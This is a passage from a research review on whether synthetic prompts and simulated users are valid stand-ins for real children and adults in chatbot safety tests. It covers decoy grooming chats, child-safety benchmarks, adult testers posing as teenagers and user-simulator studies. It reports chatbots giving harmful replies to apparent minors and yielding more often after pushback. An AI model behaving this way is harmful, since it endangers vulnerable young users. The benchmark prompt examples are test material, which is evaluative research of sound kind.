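Decoy chats do show which tactics offenders commonly use. In *Online Child Sexual Grooming Discourse*, Lorenzo-Dus, Evans and Mullineux-Morgan (2023) used the same list of tactics to label the whole Perverted Justice archive and a set of UK police chats with real children. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus report that the relative frequency of the main tactics was highly similar in both. This is compatible with the absence of blackmail, because two sets of chats can share their most common tactics and still differ in how offenders react to a refusal.

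The archive is probably most reliable for the beginning of a conversation, when a decoy has had little chance to influence the offender. Chiang and Grant point out that an offender's first moves depend less on the other person's responses than later moves do.

It is still uncertain whether decoy chats are good enough for training detection software. Bihani and Rayz trained separate programs on decoys', officers' and victims' chats to grade short stretches of chat by severity. Overall F1 scores were about 0.60 for decoy chats, 0.68 for victims' chats and 0.71 for officers' chats. The decoy chats contained more words outside the programs' vocabulary (31%, compared with 21% in the victims' chats), and Bihani and Rayz link such words to errors.

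These scores show that the decoy chats were harder to grade, not that a program trained on them fails to protect children. But in a companion study, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025), programs estimated a numerical risk score, and their overall error was slightly lower for decoy chats than for the other two groups. Neither study ran the more useful test, which would be to train a program on decoy chats and run it on real victims' chats, as Ghanadian and colleagues did with synthetic and real suicidal posts.

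### Messages that teenagers donated

Researchers can now obtain some real messages without going through the police. In *Instagram Data Donation* (2022), Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues describe a website they built where people aged 13 to 21 could upload their downloaded Instagram archives, including private messages, and label them for research on online safety. Minors had to agree to take part and have a parent's consent. Each participant received a $50 gift card, according to *Calculating Connection vs. Risk* (2025). *Unfiltered* (2025) reports that by mid-2022, 195 people had donated 32,055 conversations containing more than seven million messages.

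The donors also marked the conversations that had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe, so researchers have the young people's own judgments, which an adult reader can only guess at.

The collection is not a random sample of teenagers' messages. Some donors were adults by the time they took part. Participants had to have exchanged private messages with at least 15 people, and *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024) adds that they needed at least two conversations that had felt unsafe or uncomfortable. The second requirement probably makes risky messages more common in the collection than in teenagers' messages generally, and the need for parental consent may have skewed it further.

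Later projects have included young people at higher risk. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) uses 80,053 Instagram messages from 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), adolescents donated messages and filled in questionnaires, including one on how often they used social media to discuss their own or a friend's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Researchers can compare each teenager's answers with their messages.

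These teenagers were writing to other people, and most of the messages in the first collection were written before chatbots were in wide use, so the teenagers' messages cannot simply serve as chatbot prompts. But the projects show that researchers can collect private text from minors, including some at risk of suicide, with consent and ethics committee supervision.

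## Test prompts written in a child's voice

Most safety tests of how chatbots treat children contain nothing that a child wrote. They are benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the replies. Adults or language models write the child's messages, much as adult decoys posed as children in chats with groomers. Whether this distorts the results depends on how strongly chatbots react to signs that the user is a child, and on whether the prompts contain the same signs as real children's messages.

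### Where the prompts come from

*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. Xing, Wei and colleagues built on that set in *SproutBench* (2025) and tested 47 language models with 1,283 prompts for ages 0 to 18. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, which has 500 questions for ages 7 to 11. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 500 prompts that also cover adults who want to exploit children, and a child is the speaker in only four of its twelve risk categories. For *YouthSafe* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues collected 12,449 snippets of conversation between young people and chatbots to train and test software that detects risky exchanges.

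| Benchmark | Who wrote the child's messages | Real material behind them | Who reviewed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Child-LLM | Researchers, partly by rewriting prompts from adult safety tests | Studies of child behaviour, classroom interactions, online youth communities | No expert review described |
| SproutBench | GPT-4 rewrote older prompts; GPT-3.5 wrote new ones | Literature on child development | Child psychology experts (rewritten prompts); GPT-4 (new prompts) |
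| KIDBench | Researchers | Posts on X and Reddit in which adults describe children's questions | A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology |
| CAREBench | Language models | No chatbot logs | A clinical psychologist and a child-safety practitioner, for some categories |
| YouthSafe | 15 young people (3,999 snippets) and language models (8,450) | 344 conversations that the young people donated | Researchers and language models, who checked that generated snippets showed the intended risk |

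None of the five teams reports measuring how closely its test prompts match messages that children had sent to a chatbot. Yu and colleagues came closest, since they modelled their generated dialogues on real ones.

Benchmarks for children can include material taken from benchmarks for adults. Jiao and colleagues drew partly on HarmBench and similar collections, which test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests from adults. Of their prompts for younger children, 38 fall under "assisting illegal activities" and one under "reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns", while only five concern a mental health crisis or overreliance on the chatbot. They attribute the 38 to mischief by children who do not know the law, and some children surely do make such requests. But the researchers chose how many prompts to include in each category, so the proportions do not show how often children make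 these requests.

Xing and colleagues then had GPT-4 adapt prompts from this set. In their example, "Describe a fun prank" became "Tell me about a silly joke kids can play at school" for ages 7 to 12. The new wording is simpler, but the request is also milder, and a child asking about their own school might not call the pupils "kids". For the new prompts, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a template that specified an age, a behaviour, a style and a motive. They report 200 adapted and 683 new prompts, which add up to 883, not the 1,283 they give as the total. They also list 282 prompts for ages 0 to 6, when few children can type a question.

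Where experts reviewed prompts, they judged whether a child might plausibly say such things. Both of KIDBench's reviewers considered its scenarios representative of children's concerns. The psychologist who checked some of CAREBench's prompts rated 73% of them very realistic and 88% very plausible, and the team revised those flagged in the review. As with the suicide notes, such ratings are weak evidence that the prompts match real messages. Clinicians are also most familiar with how children talk to clinicians, and children may write differently to a chatbot.

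One CAREBench prompt shows how hard it is to judge whether a test prompt matches the way children write. The speaker's parents have taken away a phone after finding out about an AI friend. The message is in lower case and compares the window to "some kind of portal to another world". The lower case suggests a teenager, but the commas and apostrophes are all in place, and the mention of the parents gives the chatbot a cue that the user is probably a minor. Some teenagers may well write like this, but a reviewer can't tell from the prompt how many do.

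Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, involved clinicians at more stages. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17 and stated whether each came from one real case, several cases, a common pattern or their imagination. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians rated the model "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked the replies. Such a check would have been comparatively easy to add, because teenagers can mark lines that sound wrong without talking to a chatbot or revealing anything about themselves.

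Of these teams, only Yu and colleagues obtained real conversations with chatbots. Eleven teenagers, with their parents' consent, and four young adults exported their chat histories from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, and chose which parts to share. To cover more risks, the team also had GPT-4o devise scenarios and another model, DeepSeek R1, write the dialogues.

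In the finished collection, 23% of the real snippets are unsafe, compared with 79% of the generated ones. Undue influence or manipulation appears in 36% of the unsafe real snippets and 11% of the unsafe generated ones. The difference is deliberate, because Yu and colleagues wanted a balanced set for training, but it means that a failure rate calculated over the whole collection would not describe teenagers' actual use. The real snippets alone would not give a reliable rate either, because they come from 15 volunteers who chose what to share.

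Yu and colleagues also tested how much each kind of text contributed to their detection program. Training on everything gave an F1 score of 0.88. Without the real conversations, the score fell to 0.85, mainly because the program raised more false alarms. Without the generated ones, it fell to 0.76, and the program missed a third of the risky snippets. The comparison somewhat favours the generated text because it made up 73% of the test snippets, but the result still agrees with Ghanadian and colleagues' finding that synthetic posts usefully supplement real ones.

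### When the chatbot can tell that a child is asking

Arif and colleagues measured how much signs of a child affect chatbots' responses by asking the same questions in three ways. The version with no cues was the question alone, for example "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" The version with implicit cues added wording or context that suggests a child without giving an age. In this example, the speaker first describes praising a school friend's funny-looking drawing to make her smile. For the version with an explicit age, the researchers again used the question alone but gave the chatbot a standing instruction that it was responding to a child aged 7 to 11.

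Thirteen models answered all 500 questions. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support and setting suitable limits. With no cues, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implicit cues raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model, and the stated age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. The average gain was 0.89 points from implicit cues and a further 0.78 points from the stated age.

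A benchmark will therefore overstate how well a chatbot protects children if its prompts contain more cues than real children's messages do. Suppose every test prompt contains implicit cues, only 30% of real messages do, and nothing else differs. Replies to the other 70% would lack the 0.89-point gain, so the average reply to a real child would score about 0.62 points lower than the benchmark average. If real messages contained stronger cues than the prompts, the benchmark would understate how well the chatbot protects children.

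The scores for a stated age apply to an even narrower situation, in which the service already knows the user's age and includes it in the model's instructions. They do not cover children who use a parent's account, gave a false age when signing up, or type "I'm 9" in the chat. Even with the age in the instructions, replies got worse over the five turns of KIDBench's simulated conversations, at a rate that did not differ significantly from the rate without the age.

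The benchmark would mainly overstate protection against replies that don't suit a child's level of development. With no cues, the judge rated 88% of replies unsuitable by this measure, which is unsurprising because the model had no reason to think it was talking to a child. Far fewer replies enabled something harmful or escalated inappropriately, and implicit cues reduced their share only from 13.5% to 10.2%. So a child who gives no cues is more likely to get an explanation pitched at adults, or no suggestion to talk to a trusted adult, than dangerous instructions.

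The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the implicit cues conveyed more than the speaker's age. For example, the model can tell from the story about the drawing that the speaker is at school, but also that the lie was a small kindness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a concrete situation to respond to. A version with an equally detailed story from an adult would have separated this effect from that of the speaker's age. Second, the scores come from a single judge, which the researchers had not calibrated directly against experts' scores.

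Mock and colleagues found a similar benefit with simulated teenagers. They used a standing instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot how to keep teenagers safe. Across 18 chatbots, this cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures concerning emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Because the instruction combined the age with safety rules, the figures can't show the effect of stating the age alone. They do suggest that a chatbot told that the user is a teenager can still fail to respond to indirect signs of risk.

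It is less clear how many cues real children give. Arif and colleagues included questions without cues because many of the questions they found while collecting material had no obvious sign that a child was asking. But these came from posts by adults, who may have repeated a child's question and left out whatever came before it.

### How well language models imitate children

A simulated child gives realistic cues only if the model imitates children well. Three people rated 100 messages from the model that played the child in KIDBench's longer conversations. They found 70% clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor issues and 4% not childlike. Other researchers have compared models' text directly with children's language.

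*Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) used transcripts of 40 conversations with children aged 2 to 5 from CHILDES, a public collection of conversations between children and their caregivers. In a single-reply test, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 answered one remark by a real caregiver while playing a child of the right age. In a free conversation, two copies of the same model played the child and the caregiver.

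In the single-reply test, the simulated children followed the same developmental trends as real ones. When the models played older children, their sentences became longer and more complex, their words became more abstract, and they echoed the adult less. GPT-4o matched the real children better than Llama 3 on most measures.

The simulated children were less like real children in free conversation than in the single-reply test, because their sentences became considerably longer and more complex and they followed the caregiver's meaning more closely. Showing the models three exchanges from a real conversation helped only slightly to moderately. In the samples that Liu and Fourtassi print, a real child says "let's play catch", "yeah" and "almost", while GPT-4o's child exclaims "Banana! Peel! Eat!", which sounds more like a caricature of a toddler.

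The simulated caregivers erred more consistently. In every set-up, they stuck more closely to what the child had said than real caregivers do, and their remarks were less varied. This affects simulations in which a model plays both sides, because the two copies may adapt to each other's quirks. Liu and Fourtassi note that their free conversations may therefore underestimate how well a model would do with a real partner. The finding is about simulated adults, so it is not evidence that simulated children are too agreeable.

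Transcribed speech from children under six is also very different from what a ten-year-old types. For *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?*, Woloszyn and Gagl (2025) instead used 1,922 written descriptions of eight picture stories from an existing German collection. The 251 primary-school pupils who wrote them were 9.6 years old on average. Woloszyn and Gagl showed the same pictures to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and told it that it was a 9.6-year-old child. They later repeated this with GPT-4o and included two of the pupils' descriptions of other stories as examples. They measured length in tokens, which here are roughly words.

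| | Pupils | Model without examples | Model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per text | 111 | 189 | 83 |
| Different words in all texts | 6,364 | 3,855 | 2,354 |
| Median sentence length | 10 | 16 | 11 |

The examples brought the model's sentences close to the pupils' in length, but its vocabulary remained much smaller. Text length doesn't fully explain the smaller vocabulary, because the model without examples wrote far more than the pupils and still used fewer different words. Nouns made up 30% of the pupils' words and 24% of the model's, even with examples. Woloszyn and Gagl also compared how the words in each collection related to one another in meaning. The correlation between these relationships in the model's texts and in the pupils' was only 0.1 without examples and 0.2 with them, where 1 would be a perfect match.

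Some of the difference is due to the instructions. Every request described the same average child, so nothing prompted the model to write like 251 different ones. Describing a different child each time might help, but a tester might not think to ask for everything the pupils did. For example, some left out so much punctuation that 29 "sentences" ran to more than 100 words. The comparison doesn't cover children's spelling, because Woloszyn and Gagl used a version of the pupils' texts with corrected spelling.

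Newer models now outperform the ones used in both studies, so the exact gaps are probably out of date. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, because Ghanadian and colleagues also found it in synthetic suicidal posts.

### What children write to chatbots

There is little evidence of what children really send to chatbots, so it is hard to judge how well test prompts imitate them. Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models*, invited children aged 5 to 12 at museums in the San Francisco Bay Area to ask ChatGPT anything they wanted. The researchers list 16 of the questions, all from children aged 5 to 8. None is longer than 12 words, and none mentions the child's age. Nine are about the chatbot itself, such as "Are you lying?" and "Do you like yourself?" By contrast, Safe-Child-LLM has 15 prompts in which the user treats the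 chatbot as a human, all of them for teenagers.

The list contains only highlights, and the setting will have affected what the children asked. A researcher sat beside each child and typed the questions, so the children had little privacy and no need to give their age. The list also doesn't show how the children would have spelled their questions.

Messages to companion apps seem to be much longer. Aura (2025), a company that sells parental-monitoring software, reported that children's messages to AI companions averaged 163 words, compared with 12 in a typical text to a friend. The figure covers what Aura defines as companion apps, which are chatbots for ongoing personal conversation, and not apps designed for tasks such as homework. A minority who write long stories could raise the average considerably. In another report, Aura found that users who discussed violent topics with companion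 apps wrote more than 1,000 words a day. Prompts of one or two sentences do not represent this kind of use.

According to the same report, children used AI for companionship 42% of the time. Just over a third of chats turned violent, and half of the violent ones included sexual role-play. A peer-reviewed study by Aura and the University of North Carolina covered 3,363 users aged up to 17 and more than 42,000 days of conversation in 2025. It concluded that young people use AI mainly as a tool, but that risks arise particularly in role-play. These findings are compatible, since 42% is less than half. All the children had parents who had installed monitoring software, and Aura benefits commercially from results that worry parents.

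Evidence on how often young people reveal their age is even weaker. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), half of the Character.AI users who gave their age in a community channel said they were 13 to 17. But the channel invites people to give their age when they introduce themselves, and a chatbot may not.

Public posts cannot easily fill the gap, because researchers often need clues to a writer's age to find young writers. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a language model picked out Reddit posts that were probably by teenagers. It accepted posts that stated the writer's age or had enough other clues, such as homework, classmates or parental control. It was instructed to treat slang as weak evidence. This is a sensible way to keep adults out of the sample, but it also leaves out teenagers who write about loneliness without giving these clues.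 Test prompts modelled on the selected posts would therefore contain too many clues.

The conversations that Yu and colleagues collected would be better for counting cues, because the researchers knew the donors' ages without having to infer them from the messages. Even a count from 15 people would be a better starting point than the invented 30% in the calculation above.

### Adults who pose as teenagers

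Some organisations test chatbots by having adults pose as teenagers. They include Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families about media, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harm. In 2025, the Center published *Fake Friend*, a report on ChatGPT and vulnerable teenagers. Other researchers have since rerun the Center's prompts.

A tester who opens an account as a 13-year-old can test the whole product, including any age checks, filters and hidden instructions the company has added. Mock and colleagues tested models through their programming interfaces and had to approximate companies' instructions for young users, many of which are secret. A human tester can also respond to each reply as it comes, and no child sees the harmful replies.

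A single conversation can show that a failure is possible. If a chatbot tells a user whose account gives an age of 13 how to hide an eating disorder, the company has a problem to fix, even if few real teenagers would have phrased the request that way. Synthetic prompts can also help people work out what a good reply would be. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), researchers showed child-safety experts pairs of chatbot replies to 12 synthetic prompts. The researchers chose replies that differed, for instance in length or in whether the chatbot refused, and did not present the prompts as a sample of real use.

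Posing as a teenager is much less suitable for estimating how often real teenagers receive harmful replies. Testers are looking for failures, so they have a reason to persist after a refusal, just as decoys had a reason to keep an offender talking. Mock and colleagues measured the effect of persistence by running simulated conversations until the chatbot set a limit, then continuing from the same point with different replies from the teenager. Without the standing instruction about teenagers, pushing back raised failures by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for advice on medication. With the instruction, the increase for diagnosis was still 9.9 points. The amount the teenager disclosed made less difference than whether they pushed back or declined help.

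A tester who always pushes back will tend to find more failures than teenagers who sometimes give up. Real teenagers may be just as persistent, but the simulations can't show how often they are.

Testers may also make a chatbot look safer than it is. A tester has a reason to state an age early, because it makes a failure harder to dispute, but many real users might not state one. If chatbots react to a typed age as they did to the ages in KIDBench's instructions, stating it would improve the replies. The failure rate from such a test could be too high because the tester persisted, or too low because the tester revealed an age. Publishing the transcripts would let readers see how often testers did each.

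## Simulated and real users among ordinary adults

Several teams have recruited ordinary adults, recorded what they typed to a chatbot, then had a language model play the same users and compared the two sets of conversations. The studies covered medical questions, customer service, programming and writing. They show what simulated users get wrong in settings where researchers can check them against real users, but they do not cover people in crisis.

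### Patients played by people and by a model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

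The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and in a third version they had GPT-4o play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

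The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more later. People were also poor at picking the right condition from the models' answers, which typically offered two or three possibilities, about a third of them correct.

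Small differences in wording may also have mattered. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one participant to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers told GPT-4o to simulate patients with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, put the scenario into lay language and keep its messages short. It held ten conversations about each scenario with each of the three models, 300 in all. The simulated patients did better than people at both choosing the level of care and naming conditions, but a tester who knew the size of that gap could correct for it. The larger problem is that the simulations failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated and human results had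 matched closely, a scenario on which simulated patients scored 10 points higher would have been about 10 points easier for people too. In the fitted lines, the difference for people is only 2 to 3 points for the level of care, and none or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide, but even their upper ends are well below 10 points.

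Lack of variety is probably one reason. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. One model following one set of instructions behaved much the same way each time, whereas people differ in what they think is worth mentioning and how much they trust the reply. If a chatbot fails one person in ten because of how that person describes a problem, repeated simulations could easily miss that failure.

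GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when told to play a patient. When the researchers asked it directly, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so as the patient it may have selected the symptoms that mattered and identified the right answer when one appeared. The results for level of care fit this explanation, because simulated patients did as well as the models alone, while real people did worse. Bean and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they collected the human data in 2024, so a newer model might do better.

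### Customers who were too easy to serve

Customer service is simpler to study, because the user has a definite request and a computer can check the outcome. In the τ-bench benchmark, an AI agent working for an airline or a shop can look up and change bookings and orders, while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with three people attempting each. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

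They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- error reaction, such as frustration, accusations or a change of approach
- ratings, or how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers
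- outcomes, or how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty

The first four scores come from counting features of the messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the formula is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

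The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 27th with 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 74.7.

The simulators tended to give information too early and to cooperate too readily. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full, courteous sentences and finished in three. In another, the agent had the wrong flight booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said did not match. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations,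 but the counts show the same pattern. GPT-4o and another simulator switched to a new approach about twice as often as people did, where a person might have complained.

Such customers make the agent look better. By the benchmark's automatic check, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The rates were lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism, so a low success rate does not show that a simulated user is lifelike.

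The index is limited by its reliance on word lists and simple text patterns. Its measure of error reactions counts frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Averaging the six scores can also hide a serious fault in one of them.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini's simulated users more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and frustration did not increase. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one attempt with one model, so it shows only that correcting one habit by instruction can make others worse.

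Simulated users may also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The simulations also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

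### Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

Comparing averages can miss a lack of variety in simulated users. If half of real users are curt and half are effusive, a simulator that is always moderately polite matches their average but resembles none of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how often each kind of behaviour occurs among real users (P) and simulated ones (Q).

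They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model had summarised what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversation with another chatbot. The comparison had four steps:

1. Describe the behaviour. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, leaving out the topic. It covers six facets: requests, responses to the chatbot, background information, communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as thanking or refusing.
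2. Embed the descriptions. A second model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Cluster them. An algorithm called k-means sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups of similar ones.
4. Compare the shares. P(c) is the share of real conversations that fall in cluster c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones.

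The fourth step uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL(P‖Q) = sum over clusters of P(c) × ln[P(c) / Q(c)]

backward KL(Q‖P) = sum over clusters of Q(c) × ln[Q(c) / P(c)]

Forward KL is large when the simulator rarely does something that real users often do. Backward KL is large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence takes both kinds of error into account by comparing P and Q with their average, M:

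JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about .693, which it reaches when real and simulated users never share a cluster.

Suppose there were only three clusters, with these invented shares:

| Cluster | Real users (P) | Simulated users (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Detailed requests | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
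| Friendly messages with thanks | 20% | 50% | 35% |

The forward divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 1.151 − 0.122 − 0.183 = 0.846. The backward divergence is −0.115 + 0.182 + 0.458 = 0.525. The forward figure is larger because half of the real users give short commands and the simulator almost never does. The JS divergence is 0.148, the average of the divergences from M for real users (0.120) and simulated users (0.175).

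If the simulator never gave short commands, the forward divergence would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues avoid this by adding a small amount to every share before they calculate KL. This makes the two distributions look more alike, so their KL figures are not directly comparable with their JS figures, which need no such adjustment.

For a safety test, the forward error is usually more dangerous, because nobody has seen how the chatbot responds to a behaviour missing from the test. The backward error may even be deliberate. Mehri and colleagues point out that a tester may want simulators to produce rare or hostile messages as a stress test.

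### How far the simulators were from real users

The researchers measured how much two groups of real people differ by matching each conversation with one in which another real user had a similar goal. The JS divergence between the two groups was .028 for coding and .020 for writing. Even the best simulators were much further from real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest divergence on coding, at .246. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write users' messages, had the lowest on writing, at .411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations, so that score probably makes it look better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next on writing, at .466. The worst simulator scored .608 on coding and .660 on writing, close to the maximum.

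Simulated users matched real users more closely in what they asked for than in how they wrote. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence was .126 for requests and .202 for background information, but .550 for communication style. Its simulated users were rarely terse or businesslike, and they were friendlier and more grateful than real ones. Most simulators also scored badly on both schemes for labelling messages, but one scheme is a less reliable guide because the two groups of real users already differed by more than .32 on it.

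When Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations themselves instead of the descriptions of behaviour, GPT-5.4's divergence fell from .248 to .054 on coding and from .479 to .282 on writing. The simulators were pursuing real users' goals, so their conversations covered the same subjects in much the same vocabulary, which masked the differences in behaviour. Similarly, if a tester embeds synthetic prompts and real messages about self-harm and finds that they lie close together, the result might mean only that both are about self-harm.

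Mehri and colleagues checked the method, and it held up reasonably well. They showed 15 students sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students found the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of the simulators barely changed when the researchers varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000.

Still, two features of the set-up may inflate the gap. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people's messages depend partly on the replies they get. The simulators also had to end each conversation with a stop signal, and the phrases that mark simulated behaviour include "direct termination", so the descriptions may reflect the signal as well as the behaviour. Neither feature affects the comparison between the two groups of real users, so some of the ninefold difference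 on coding may come from the set-up rather than the simulators.

Using several simulators did not help much, because many of them erred in the same way. In 30% of comparisons between simulators, the JS divergence was below .10. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users only to .226 on coding and .459 on writing. If a chatbot passes a test with three simulated users from different companies, the three passes are therefore not independent evidence.

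### Good in one setting, poor in another

Seven simulators appear in both of these studies, listed here from best to worst on the customer service index:

| Simulator | Customer service index (higher is closer to people) | JS, coding (lower is closer) | JS, writing (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | .343 | .537 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.6 | .469 | .615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | .427 | .613 |
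| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | .334 | .533 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | .349 | .411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | .246 | .466 |
| humanlm-opinion | 46.9 | .247 | .531 |

The simulators that did better in customer service mostly did worse in coding and writing. Closeness to people in customer service has a rank correlation of −0.68 with closeness in coding and −0.75 with closeness in writing, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven simulators are too few to establish a true reversal, and the index scores of the middle five are within three points of one another. But nothing here suggests that a simulator that imitates one kind of user well will also imitate another well. The clearest case is humanlm-opinion, another model trained to imitate people, which came last of all 31 simulators in customer service but was almost level with the best in coding.

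A simulated customer has to follow a set of instructions and pass on details such as names and order numbers, and the specially trained models struggled with this. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In the coding and writing conversations, a simulator had only a general goal, and a casual, abrupt style made it more like real users.

The measures differed too. One team counted words and phrases and the other compared descriptions of behaviour, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the setting. But both teams measured communication style. UserLM-8b came closest to real users' style of all 24 simulators on both coding and writing, but it scored higher on style than only four of the 31 simulators in customer service. A developer who has validated a simulator on everyday requests would need to check it again before using it to play someone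 who is lonely or suicidal.

### When the people were also playing a part

The researchers gave participants in the medical and customer service studies a role to play, much as Shneidman gave volunteers the role of a man about to die. The participants had no symptoms to worry about and no money at stake. Both teams acknowledge this, and Bean and colleagues note that their design left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. The WildChat users were pursuing their own goals, so the coding and writing comparisons do not have this weakness.

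An older study shows that paid participants can differ from real users even on an everyday task. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared 102 calls by recruited students to an automated bus information line in Pittsburgh with 200 calls from the public. The students talked for longer and got a result in 80.7% of calls, compared with 67% for the public. Real callers interrupted more and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues conclude that the students were more patient and tried harder, and suggest that real callers may have been distracted by their surroundings or worried about missing a bus. The students called from a quiet laboratory with tasks the researchers had set, which could also explain the differences.

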